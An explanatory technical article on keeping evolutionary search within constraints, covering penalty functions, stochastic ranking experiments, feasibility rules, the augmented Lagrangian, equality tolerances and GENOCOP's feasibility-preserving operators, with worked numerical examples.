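# Keeping evolutionary search within bounds: constraints, safety filters and human selection

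## How evolutionary search works and where limits can be placed on it

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, copy them with changes, score the results, and draw most of the next round's parents from the better-scoring ones. Engineers use it for problems that no known formula solves directly, such as designing lens systems, timetables, control software and, more recently, computer code. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace three separate versions of it from the 1960s: Fogel's evolutionary programming and Holland's genetic algorithms in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies in Germany. Researchers began to treat these as variants of one technology only in the early 1990s.

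Lehman, Clune and colleagues write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from the field, that evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection occur together. It does not require living matter. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, called the genotype, and variation means altering the copy. The genotype produces a phenotype, such as a number, a program or a robot gait, and the phenotype's score is its fitness.

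### One generation by hand

TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* presents a teaching example by David Goldberg that is small enough to follow on paper. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is 31, but the program works only from scores. Each genotype is a string of five binary digits, the phenotype is the number it represents, and the fitness is that number squared. The population starts as four random strings.

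| String | Number | Fitness | Share of total fitness | Copies drawn as parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% | 1 |

The program evaluates each string to fill in the fitness column. It then selects strings by spinning a weighted roulette wheel four times, and each string's chance on a spin equals its share of the total fitness. Here the program selects 24 twice and never selects 8, so 8 leaves no offspring.

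Crossover then pairs the parents at random, cuts both strings in each pair at a random point and swaps the tails. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth digit gives 01100 and 11001, which are 12 and 25. Cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second gives 11011 and 10000, which are 27 and 16. The average fitness rises from 293 to 439 and the best from 576 to 729.

The last operator is mutation, which occasionally flips a digit. Goldberg's trace leaves it out. In the second generation, the wheel happens to drop 12, the only string with a 1 in the middle position. Swapping tails cannot bring that 1 back, so every later string has a 0 there and none can exceed 27. Mutation could flip that digit, turning 11011 (27) into 11111 (31).

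With roulette selection, one very fit candidate can take over the population in a few rounds. Most people now use tournaments instead, drawing a few candidates at random and keeping the best of them. Larger tournaments increase selection pressure. Whatever the scheme, Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains. A requirement has no influence on what evolves unless it is included in the fitness function or elsewhere in the program.

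The newest systems keep this loop but use a language model for the variation step. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model mutates a single parent program by proposing a targeted edit and performs crossover by combining ideas from two or more parents. These deliberate edits replace the random ones of classical systems, but selection is largely unchanged.

### The constrained problem

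The loop has no step that forbids anything. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, makes this point about the whole family: these are unconstrained procedures, and whoever applies them to a problem with constraints has to add the constraints. The standard formal statement, as Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011), in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization*, give it, is:

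minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p

Here x is a candidate, usually a list of numbers, and f is the quantity to minimise. Maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. Upper and lower bounds on each number define the search space S. The candidates in S that satisfy every constraint gᵢ and hⱼ make up the feasible region F.

A search also needs to register how badly a candidate breaks the rules. The usual measure is total constraint violation:

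v(x) = Σᵢ max(0, gᵢ(x)) + Σⱼ |hⱼ(x)|

Each satisfied inequality adds nothing to v(x), and each broken one adds the amount of the excess. Equalities need some slack, because random changes almost never produce an exact value. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (Hellwig and Beyer, 2018) therefore counts an equality as satisfied when it is off by at most a small margin δ. Other versions square the inequality terms, or rescale every constraint first so that one measured in large units does not dominate the total. In all of them, v(x) is zero inside F, up to that margin, and positive outside.

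Suppose the number example also required x to be at most 26. Then f(x) = −x², and the only constraint is g(x) = x − 26 ≤ 0. The candidate 27 violates the constraint by 1, and 31 violates it by 5. The best string of the generation above is now infeasible.

In that example, 27 of the 32 possible numbers are feasible, but the share can be much smaller. *Helper and Equivalent Objectives* (2019) lists estimates for a standard set of 24 test problems from a 2006 competition. In at least half of them, the feasible region takes up less than one ten-thousandth of the search space. A search on such a problem may spend most of its effort finding even one feasible solution.

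### Where a limit can act

One option is to choose a representation that cannot encode forbidden candidates. If the rule were "nothing above 15", four binary digits would be enough. For a limit of 26, the program would need five binary digits and a decoder that maps all 32 possible strings onto the numbers 0 to 26. A good decoder must be able to produce every feasible candidate, and small changes in the code should make small changes in the result. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello report that decoders did very well in early comparisons but have since become rare because of their difficulty and the computation they require.

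A designer can also place limits in the variation operators, by building mutation and crossover so that feasible parents have only feasible children. Whether this is practical depends on the constraint. In *The COMOGA Method*, Surry and Radcliffe (1997) separate explicit constraints, which can be checked by inspecting the candidate, from implicit ones, which take a substantial computation to check. For example, "x is at most 26" is explicit, while a cap on the pressure on a wing is implicit because finding the pressure requires a fluid-flow simulation. Designers usually can't write an operator that respects a constraint like the cap on wing pressure.

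Most people build the limit into the score, as a penalty that grows with the violation. This works for almost any constraint, but a candidate can still break the limit and score well if its other gains outweigh the penalty. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), a study of language-model search, uses a cruder version that gives a fitness of zero to any output the program cannot parse.

A limit can also restrict which candidates may reproduce, without changing the score. Such a limit can rank every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, or it can set a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet to become a parent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a current form for programs that rewrite themselves. Each new version runs against a frozen copy of its parent under the same random seeds and budget, and an independent evaluator decides whether to admit it.

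Limits placed anywhere except in the representation and the operators normally let the program try a bad candidate before they act on it. This is harmless when a trial only squares a number, but when it runs a motor or doses a patient, the limit has to act earlier, as a safety filter between variation and testing. In the classification that Hellwig and Beyer use, some constraints can be checked in advance and others only by running the simulation; the search may break some along the way but must never break others; and some are hidden, meaning that the problem statement does not contain them. A filter is hard to build because it can directly apply only the constraints that are checkable in advance, and for the others it needs a prediction, which can be wrong.

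Finally, in interactive evolution, a person looks at the candidates and chooses the parents. Lehman and colleagues compare ordinary fitness functions to a horse breeder's choices, which a person makes directly in interactive evolution. That person can reject a candidate for a reason nobody thought to write down, but only as fast as they can look at the candidates.

### Why selection pushes against limits

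Limits and scores are often opposed, because people set limits on weight, cost, stress or speed when more of these would otherwise improve the score. Infeasible candidates therefore turn up more often than they would if limits and scores were unrelated.

The mathematical form of this is that the best feasible candidate often sits on the boundary of F, with some constraint at its exact limit. Such a constraint is called active. In the example the best feasible number is 26, right at the edge. Schoenauer and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, took this as a common situation and built a search that moved only along the boundary. On a 20-variable test function it reached 0.80, where an earlier penalty-based method had got about 0.76. (It also had a far larger budget, up to 120,000 candidates against 20,000 evaluations, so the gap is not all due to the boundary.)

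In one well-known set of test problems, 10 of 11 have at least one active constraint at the optimum, according to the characteristics listed in *Solving the G-problems in less than 500 iterations* (2015). Equality constraints are active at every feasible point by definition, so a fairer count excludes the problems that have them, which gives 7 of the remaining 8. These benchmarks are not a sample of practical problems. The evidence for real-world problems is mostly expert judgement. In *On the edge of feasibility*, Bonyadi and Michalewicz (2014) call active constraints at the optimum "highly probable" in many of them.

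The pattern has exceptions. If the best candidate in all of S is feasible, it is also the best in F, and the constraint does not worsen the best achievable result. Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *GNBG-C* to build test problems with a known answer, including some where the unconstrained optimum lies exactly on the boundary. In those problems a constraint is active but excludes no better candidate, so a count of active constraints somewhat overstates how often a search could gain by crossing the boundary.

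When violating a constraint can raise the score, the pressure towards violations grows as the search succeeds. Early on, a mutation can improve the score in many permissible ways. Once the population has gathered around the best feasible candidate, any further improvement in raw score must be a violation, because by definition no feasible candidate scores better.

Inheritance then multiplies any forbidden candidate that gets through. Independent random guessing would also produce one now and then, but it would have no effect on later guesses. If one birth in 10,000 produces a mutation that scores well by breaking a rule, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 63 per cent after 10,000 births and above 99.9 per cent after 100,000. Under roulette selection, a candidate's expected number of copies is its fitness divided by the population average, so a variant that stays 20 per cent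 above average will grow about sixfold in ten generations while it is still rare, as long as copying keeps it intact. In Goldberg's second generation, 27 gets two of the four parent places. If the rule about 26 were written down but not built into the program, half the parents would be infeasible after a single round.

Inheritance's contribution in present-day systems is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents a language-model system for evolving programs, includes a test with inheritance switched off, so that the model kept getting the original prompt and program. On a problem about packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat the published result of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent. The version without inheritance fell short, but so did a plain evolutionary version that had inheritance and lacked CodeEvolve's other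 components. Advantages do build up in such systems, but the agents also repeat a good deal of work. In nearly all of the 121 runs recorded in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), they put back code that they had earlier deleted.

### Three ways a bound can fail

When a search delivers a candidate that the people running it did not want to allow, there are three possible explanations. Comparing what the program measured, what a perfect check of the written constraints would have found, and what people intended shows which one applies.

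A program can measure a violation correctly and still fail to enforce the limit. If the number example has a penalty of 10 points for each unit above 26, then 31 scores 961 − 50 = 911, while the best permitted number, 26, scores 676. The program therefore breeds from 31, and the penalty would have to exceed 57 points a unit for 26 to score highest. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* that a badly chosen penalty can produce a final set of infeasible solutions. Some leniency during the search is often deliberate, because when the optimum lies on the boundary, it helps to approach it from both sides. Leniency becomes a failure if infeasible candidates survive into the final answer, or if merely trying one does harm.

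An evaluator can also fail to detect a violation that a perfect check would have found. Lehman and colleagues describe software evolved to brake landing aircraft in a simulator. It soon scored almost perfectly because some computed forces were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. A heavier penalty doesn't help, because it is multiplied by a measured violation of zero. More search makes the problem worse, since every extra candidate is another chance to hit the flaw.

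The remaining possibility is that a candidate meets every written constraint and is still unacceptable, because the written constraints don't fully capture the intended ones. An evolved lens system in the same collection met the formal specification and outperformed the published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Neither a better evaluator nor stricter enforcement would have caught this, because nobody had written down a limit on lens size. People tend to find such omissions by looking at results they dislike, which can take a while. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions.

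## Penalties and feasibility ranking: the stochastic ranking experiments

Penalty functions are the oldest way to constrain an evolutionary search. Coello Coello traces them to Richard Courant, who proposed them in the 1940s for ordinary mathematical optimisation. Whether a penalty keeps the population inside the feasible region depends on its size and shape. A problem with one variable can show both effects.

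### A penalty on one variable

Suppose the task is to minimise x between −10 and 10, subject to x ≥ 1. The best feasible candidate is x = 1, right on the limit. A candidate below the limit violates it by 1 − x, and its penalised score is the objective plus a weight r times some function of that violation. Many people square the violation:

F(x) = x + r · max(0, 1 − x)²

Below the limit, the slope of F is 1 − 2r(1 − x), so F is lowest at x = 1 − 1/(2r), where the slope is zero. That point is infeasible for every finite r. (For r under 1/22, the formula gives a point below −10, so the minimum is at −10.) Raising the weight shrinks the violation but never removes it, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. A candidate at 0.99 improves the objective by 0.01 and adds a penalty of only 0.0001r. However large r is, a small enough violation improves the objective by more than the penalty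 it adds.

A linear penalty behaves quite differently:

F(x) = x + r · max(0, 1 − x)

Now the slope below the limit is 1 − r everywhere. If r is above 1, every step below the limit worsens the score, so the minimum is at exactly x = 1. If r is below 1, every such step improves the score, so the search continues to −10.

| Weight r | Minimum with the quadratic penalty | Minimum with the linear penalty |
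|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Mathematicians call a penalty exact when some finite weight puts the best score at the best feasible candidate. The condition follows from comparing that candidate, x*, with any infeasible x. Writing p(x) for the penalty before weighting, x scores worse than x* only if r is larger than

(f(x*) − f(x)) / p(x)

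and this has to hold for every infeasible x in the search space. For the linear penalty the ratio is 1 everywhere, which is the threshold in the table. For the quadratic penalty it is 1/(1 − x), which grows without bound as x approaches 1 from below, so no weight is enough. In the earlier example with whole numbers up to 26, the ratio is 53 for 27 and 57 for 31, which is where the threshold of 57 came from.

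An exact penalty keeps the best-scoring candidate inside the limit, but setting one requires knowing the most that the objective can gain per unit of violation anywhere in the search space. People usually run an evolutionary search because they lack this kind of knowledge about the objective.

Coello Coello gives the standard advice for choosing a penalty weight, the minimum penalty rule, which is to keep the penalty just above the level at which infeasible candidates would win. With a very heavy penalty, the population moves quickly into the interior of the feasible region and has trouble getting back to the boundary, where the optimum often is. If the feasible region is in separate pieces, the population also tends to stay in the first piece it reaches.

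Interior penalties approach the limit from the permitted side. In the example, the method adds t/(x − 1) to the objective above the limit and rejects all other candidates. The minimum is then at 1 + √t, which is always feasible. However, the search needs a feasible candidate to start from. For many problems people use evolution to solve, finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is always fast.

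### Choosing the weight

The death penalty avoids the choice by rejecting infeasible candidates or giving them all the worst possible score. No candidate that the program has measured as infeasible can then become a parent, as long as feasible ones are available. But the rejected candidates provide no information for selection, and early in a run every candidate may be infeasible. For example, *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) estimates that the feasible region of benchmark problem g10, which has eight variables, fills 0.0010 per cent of the search space. At that rate, a random starting population of 200 has a 99.8 per cent chance of containing no feasible candidate. All 200 then have the same score, so choosing parents by score is the same as choosing them at random.

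A static penalty keeps a fixed weight throughout the run. Homaifar and colleagues refined this by defining several levels of violation for each constraint, with a heavier weight for each higher level. Coello Coello calculates that with six constraints and two levels, the user has to supply 30 numbers. Kuri Morales instead scored infeasible candidates only by how many constraints they satisfied. This takes almost no tuning, but a candidate that barely misses a limit scores the same as one that misses it by a wide margin, and on one test function the method needed a separate evolutionary search to supply the starting population.

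Dynamic penalties grow with time. In the version by Joines and Houck, the weight in generation t is (C·t)^α, with C = 0.5 and α equal to 1 or 2. On the one-variable problem with a squared violation and α = 1, the minimum in generation t is at 1 − 1/t, so it moves towards the limit during the run. The idea is to explore freely at first and enforce the limit later. If the unconstrained optimum is far from the best feasible candidate, though, the lenient early phase takes the population to the wrong part of the search space.

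Adaptive penalties replace the schedule with feedback from the population. One early scheme adjusts the weight according to whether the best candidates of recent generations were feasible, and another according to the balance of feasible and infeasible candidates in the current population. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello point out that all such schemes share a weakness, because an adjustment based on the current state of the search may not still be useful some generations later.

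### Ranking without a weight

In 2000 Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao proposed getting rid of the weight altogether. Their argument, set out by Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, starts from the fact that many searches use only the order of the candidates and ignore the sizes of their scores. In such a search, the weight matters only through the pairs it puts in one order or the other. Take a candidate a with the better objective value and a candidate b with the smaller penalty. Their order flips at the weight

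r = (f(b) − f(a)) / (p(a) − p(b))

which Runarsson and Yao call the critical penalty coefficient of the pair. The figure of 57 above is the critical coefficient for 31 and 26. If the weight is below every critical coefficient in the population, the objective settles every comparison and the constraints have no effect. If the weight is above all of them, the penalty settles every disputed comparison. Weights in between give a mixture, and the useful range shifts from generation to generation because the population does. A book chapter, *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, puts the conclusion in general form: using a different penalty function is equivalent to using a different selection scheme.

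Since the weight only determines what share of the comparisons each criterion settles, the designer may as well set that share directly. Stochastic ranking does this with a single probability P, through a randomised version of bubble sort, a simple sorting method that repeatedly swaps neighbours:

1. Put the candidates in a random order.
2. Compare the first candidate with the second. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective value goes first.
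3. If at least one is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below P, compare the two by objective alone. Otherwise compare them by penalty alone. Swap them if they are in the wrong order.
4. Move down one place and compare the next pair in the same way, until the end of the list. This is one sweep.
5. Repeat for as many sweeps as there are candidates, stopping early if a sweep changes nothing.
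6. Take the top of the list as parents.

Feasible candidates always rank ahead of infeasible ones when P = 0, and the constraints play no part when P = 1. For values in between, *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2008) shows that P matters only when objective value and constraint violation favour different candidates, because a candidate that is better on both wins whichever criterion the program uses.

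Runarsson and Yao recommend a value of P slightly below one half, where outcomes are quite sensitive to it. Suppose a candidate with a better objective value and a larger violation were compared with its rival 200 times. It would win more than half of the comparisons about 7 per cent of the time at P = 0.45, 22 per cent at P = 0.475 and 47 per cent at P = 0.5. Two candidates in a real sort aren't compared that often, but many slightly biased comparisons add up in the same way to a strong preference for feasibility, which disappears near one half.

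### The test on 13 problems

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark problems, g01 to g13, with between 2 and 20 variables. They used a plain evolution strategy with no operators designed for constraints, so that any success would be due to the ranking. Each generation had 200 candidates, and the top 30 became parents. They did 30 independent runs on each problem, each lasting at most 1,750 generations, or 350,000 candidates.

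At P = 0.45, stochastic ranking found the optimum in all 30 runs on six problems: g01, g03, g04, g08, g11 and g12. The best earlier results came from a decoder, which never found the optimum on four of those six, even though it evaluated 1.4 million candidates per run. On g06, stochastic ranking found the optimum in 20 of 30 runs. The decoder did better on average only on g02, the 20-variable problem, but six of the 30 stochastic ranking runs on g02 beat the decoder's best result.

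Next they varied P. At P = 0, results were worse on six problems and about the same on the other seven. The clearest case for tolerating infeasible candidates is g12, whose feasible region consists of 729 separate balls of radius 0.25 with centres one unit apart. If a population accepts only feasible candidates, it has to jump from one ball to another in a single mutation. Tolerating some infeasible candidates lets it cross the gaps in smaller steps.

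At P = 0.475, solution quality improved on most problems, but only 6 of the 30 runs on g10 found any feasible solution. On the other 12 problems, every run found one. The paper reports no such failure at 0.45, so raising P by 0.025 was enough to make the method fail on most g10 runs. The definition of g10 suggests why. The objective is the sum of three variables, and their bounds allow a total as low as 2,100, but the lowest feasible total is about 7,049. Comparisons by objective alone therefore favour candidates that are far from feasible.

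This failure is less dangerous than returning a forbidden solution, as a badly weighted penalty might have done. Runarsson and Yao counted only feasible solutions in their results, so a failed run produced no answer. They mention that the solution Homaifar and colleagues had published for g04 looked about as good as theirs but violated two constraints. Any of these methods can include a final check that discards infeasible answers, which adds almost no computation when the program can measure every constraint exactly.

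Ranking wasn't the only thing that mattered on g10, where cutting the learning rates for the mutation step sizes to a quarter markedly improved results. Wang and colleagues describe a more radical response to such failures by Venkatraman and Yen, who argued that a search should ignore the objective until it has a feasible candidate. Wang and colleagues object that this works poorly when the feasible region is sparse and scattered, because the population takes whichever piece it meets first. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello partly support this objection, reporting that Venkatraman and Yen's method settled too early on some test problems for about this reason.

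Runarsson and Yao reran the evolution strategy with the dynamic penalty of Joines and Houck in place of stochastic ranking, to check that the good results did not come from the strategy alone. With α = 1, stochastic ranking was better by every measure on 10 of the 13 problems, and the penalty method found no feasible solution on g03. With α = 2, the penalty method found feasible solutions on g03 but beat stochastic ranking only on g02.

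The formula for g03 suggests what went wrong. The task is to maximise a multiple of the product of ten variables, each between 0 and 1, whose squares must add up to exactly 1. The largest permitted value is 1. If every variable is 1, the value is 100,000 and the squares add up to 10, a violation of 9. Under a squared penalty with weight t/2, this infeasible point scores better than the true optimum until about generation 2,470, but the runs ended at 1,750. With weight (t/2)², it stops scoring better at about generation 70. Choosing the right schedule would have required knowing how far the objective rises outside the feasible region, and exact penalties are hard to use because they require the same knowledge.

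### Deb's rules and the ε-constrained method

In the same year Kalyanmoy Deb published a method with no parameters to set at all. It compares candidates two at a time, using three rules:

- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Scoring each feasible candidate by its objective value f(x), and each infeasible one by f_worst + v(x), gives the same order. Here f_worst is the worst objective value among the feasible candidates in the population, and v(x) is the total violation. No gain on the objective can make up for a violation, however small. If the program always keeps its best candidate, it will always have a feasible one after finding the first, but the rules don't guarantee that it will find one.

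Wang and colleagues describe the rules as stochastic ranking with P set to 0, and the rules have the drawback seen in the experiments on g12. Once most of the population is feasible, infeasible candidates rarely survive, and the search easily gets stuck at a local optimum, a candidate better than its neighbours but worse than the best one elsewhere. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello found that a great many later algorithms use the rules, often with an extra device to counter this drawback. One replaces its worst candidates with new random ones at intervals.

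The ε-constrained method, developed by Takahama and Sakai, softens the rules for part of the run. It treats a candidate as feasible if its violation is at most a threshold ε, and reduces ε to zero before the end. A current version appears in Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CSOP*, which documents an entry to a 2025 competition. With φ(x) for the average violation per constraint, it ranks candidates by

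s(x) = f(x) if φ(x) ≤ ε, and s(x) = f_max + 1 + φ(x) otherwise,

where f_max is the worst objective value in the current elite group. On the one-variable problem the best-ranked candidate would be x = 1 − ε, which moves to exactly 1 as ε falls to zero.

Tao and colleagues set ε from the population itself, so that about 80 per cent of it passes at the start. The share falls to 20 per cent halfway through the run and to about 3 per cent after four-fifths of it. For the last fifth, ε is zero and the method is the same as Deb's rules, with the same protection for feasible candidates. The method can therefore be lenient early in the run and strict at the end, unlike stochastic ranking with a fixed value of P.

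### The augmented Lagrangian

A quadratic penalty leaves a small violation because the charge is too weak close to the limit. The augmented Lagrangian, a method from classical optimisation, fixes this by adding a linear charge and adjusting its size as the run proceeds. Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms*, write it as

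L(x) = f(x) + Σ λᵢhᵢ(x) + Σ μⱼgⱼ(x) + ½ Σ ρᵢhᵢ(x)² + ½ Σ ρⱼ max(0, gⱼ(x))²

The multipliers λ and μ set the linear penalty for violating each constraint, and each ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty. The method alternates between minimising L by evolutionary search, with the multipliers held fixed, and correcting each multiplier by the remaining violation, so that λ becomes λ + ρh(x) and μ becomes max(0, μ + ρg(x)). It also raises ρ for any constraint whose violation is still too large and lowers it for the others.

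The one-variable problem shows the effect of the correction. To keep the algebra short, we write the limit as the equality x = 1, so that h(x) = x − 1, and start with λ = 0 and ρ = 2. In the first round the program minimises x + (x − 1)², which gives x = 0.5, just as with a quadratic penalty of weight 1. The correction then sets λ to 0 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1. In the second round the program minimises x − (x − 1) + (x − 1)², which simplifies to 1 + (x − 1)² and has its minimum at exactly x = 1. ρ did not have to grow, because one correction found the threshold weight that a user of the linear penalty would have had to know in advance.

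This method has the strongest theory of those discussed here. If the program solves each minimisation accurately, the method converges to a feasible point and, under further assumptions, to an optimal one. But an evolutionary search gives only an approximate answer, with no proof of how close it is. Even a point that satisfies the usual optimality equations might be a saddle point or a maximum. The program also stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns its latest candidate, feasible or not, so the result needs a final check as much as it would with a plain penalty.

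Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis tried four evolutionary methods for the inner search. The hybrid beat purely evolutionary approaches, including one that enforced the constraints with penalties, most clearly on problems with many variables. It also beat leading gradient-based solvers on landscapes with many local minima and saddle points.

### How a search uses up a tolerance

Equality constraints get a small tolerance, |h(x)| ≤ ε, which usually stays fixed throughout the run. (This ε is separate from the shrinking threshold of the ε-constrained method.) Liang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0001 for the 2006 competition, and Tao and colleagues used the same value for 2025. The tolerance enlarges the feasible region, and the best candidates turn out to lie at the outer edge of the added area.

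Problem g03 makes this easy to check by hand. If the ten squares must add up to exactly 1, the best value is 1, with every variable at about 0.31623. The tolerance lets the squares add up to as much as 1.0001. The objective at the best point is the fifth power of that sum, and 1.0001⁵ is 1.00050010001. Liang and colleagues list the optimum as −1.00050010001000, which is negative because they restate every problem as minimisation. The variables in their listed solution are about 0.31624 and their squares add up to 1.0001, so the official answer uses the entire tolerance. Violating the constraint by 0.01 per cent improves the objective by 0.05 per cent.

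The same thing happens on g11, where the true minimum is 0.75 and the listed one is 0.7499. Runarsson and Yao saw it on g05, where their best run scored 5126.497, below the supposed optimum of 5126.498. They attributed the difference to the tolerance.

This can happen without a fault in the evaluator or a weak penalty. The search would go to the same place under Deb's rules or the death penalty, because the program defines these candidates as feasible. In general, unless relaxing the equality slightly has no effect on the objective at the optimum, the objective improves on one side of the equality, and selection favours candidates on that side until they reach the edge of the tolerance. A designer who sets a tolerance of 0.0001 should therefore expect an answer that is off by 0.0001, and should ask whether an error of that size, always in the direction that improves the objective, would be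 acceptable.

Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello cite experiments in which a search using Deb's rules stayed competitive at tighter tolerances, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁵. Some methods start with a loose tolerance, so that solutions satisfying the constraint are easier to find early on, and tighten it during the run. A designer can also adjust an inequality by adding a margin. In the one-variable problem, the quadratic penalty with r = 10 falls short by 0.05, so requiring x ≥ 1.05 gives exactly 1.

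Even with the tolerance, nobody had found a feasible solution to g20, which has 14 equality constraints. The best solution Liang and colleagues could list was slightly infeasible.

### Results on current benchmarks

The yearly competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation compare many of these methods. The 2025 constrained track had 28 problems with 30 variables each, 25 runs per problem and a limit of 600,000 evaluations per run. The ε-constrained entry by Tao and colleagues came first. It uses differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones.

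The winning program won mainly because it was fast. The official score combines speed, accuracy and constraint satisfaction, and the winner led the fourth-placed entry, CL-SRDE, by 24,875 points, of which 24,764 came from speed. Of the four programs, CL-SRDE scored highest for constraint satisfaction, and an earlier version of the winner scored highest for accuracy. Tao and colleagues found no significant overall difference in the quality of the four programs' final answers when they counted any infeasible answer as worse than every feasible one (p = 0.408), but the difference in the time taken to reach a target was highly significant.

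That average hides large differences on individual problems. The winner beat the third-placed entry, UDEIII, in final quality on 16 problems, did worse on 8 and tied on 4. On problem 16, where lower scores are better, UDEIII averaged 0 and the winner 19.9. On problem 18, the winner averaged 36.5 and UDEIII about 8,000. On problem 11, CL-SRDE averaged 0.05 and the winner 9.

So no method wins on every problem, and the best method overall would be the wrong choice for a problem like problem 16. Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis compared their hybrid with classical solvers, evolution strategies and a penalty baseline, but not with these competition entries, so we don't know how it would do against them. For a new problem, it is sensible to run two or three methods that fail in different ways, and to recheck the constraints on their solutions with a tighter tolerance than in the search.

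## Operators that produce only feasible candidates: GENOCOP

Each method in the previous section lets the program create infeasible candidates and then ranks them. Such ranking is unnecessary when the operators turn feasible parents only into feasible children. Mathematicians call such operators closed on the feasible region.

Zbigniew Michalewicz and Cezary Janikow built GENOCOP, a genetic algorithm for constrained numerical problems, around this idea in 1991. It accepts any objective function but only linear constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of the variables, such as 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 6. *Handling Constraints in Genetic Algorithms* reports that GENOCOP beat traditional methods on a transportation problem with nonlinear costs.

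### How GENOCOP works

GENOCOP first uses the equality constraints to remove variables. One of its test problems has four nonnegative variables, with x₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₃ and x₂ + 2x₄ ≤ 4 among the constraints. Since x₁ and x₃ determine x₂, the program drops x₂ from the genotype and rewrites the inequality as 3x₁ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ ≤ 4. The equality then holds for every genotype, apart from rounding, so it needs no tolerance like the one the search used up on g03. *Evolutionary Operators for Continuous Convex Parameter Spaces*, by Michalewicz, Logan and Swaminathan, also reports ten runs on a problem with ten variables and three equalities. All ten beat the previous best solution, typically reaching −47.7608 against −47.7076, where lower is better.

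The program also needs at least one feasible candidate to start from. If the user supplies just one, the starting population is made up of copies of it. Crossing identical copies changes nothing, so mutation has to create the first differences between them.

To mutate a candidate, GENOCOP picks one variable, holds the others fixed and works out the lowest and highest values that variable can take. Uniform mutation draws the new value from anywhere in this range, boundary mutation jumps to one end of it, and non-uniform mutation takes steps that shrink as the run goes on. Michalewicz and colleagues illustrate the range with a two-dimensional region:

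−3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 8, and x₁² ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ + 4

At the point (2, 5), x₁ can vary from 1 to √5, about 2.24, and x₂ can vary from 4 to 6. Part of the region's boundary is a parabola, so the constraints aren't all linear. The operators still work because the region is convex, so the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

Arithmetic crossover replaces two parents x and y with the weighted averages ax + (1 − a)y and (1 − a)x + ay, where a is between 0 and 1. The original program fixed a at 0.25. With this value, the parents (2, 5) and (−1, 2) produce (−0.25, 2.75) and (1.25, 4.25), both inside the region.

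Ordinary crossover would swap the second coordinates and produce (2, 2), which is below the parabola, and (−1, 5), which is above the line. A later version of GENOCOP includes a form of this swap that tries the full exchange first and scales it back until both children are feasible. Here the second coordinates can move only a third of the way, which gives (2, 4) and (−1, 3), both on the boundary.

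### Why no generation can leave the region

If the feasible region is convex and all starting candidates are feasible, GENOCOP guarantees that all later candidates are feasible too. The proof is by induction.

The starting population is feasible by assumption. Suppose that generation t is feasible. Selection only copies candidates, so the parents are feasible. Mutation replaces one coordinate with a value from its permitted range. This range is a single interval because the region is convex, and every value in it gives a feasible child.

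For arithmetic crossover, take any linear constraint c·x ≤ b, where c·x stands for a weighted sum of the variables. If both parents satisfy it, their child z = ax + (1 − a)y satisfies

c·z = a(c·x) + (1 − a)(c·y) ≤ ab + (1 − a)b = b

The same holds for every other constraint, so the child is feasible. (If the region has curved sides, the child is feasible by the definition of convexity.) Generation t + 1 is therefore feasible, and so is every later generation.

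The proof does not use the objective function. The operators cannot produce a candidate outside the feasible region, no matter how high it would score or how long the search runs. A penalty gives no such assurance unless its weight is high enough for the particular objective.

Heuristic crossover, an operator added later, also needs a check. It extends the line from the worse parent x through the better parent y and places the child at y + r(y − x), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If (2, 5) is the better of the two parents above, only values of r below about 0.1 give a feasible child. The program tests each child, draws a new r if the child is infeasible, and stops after a set number of attempts.

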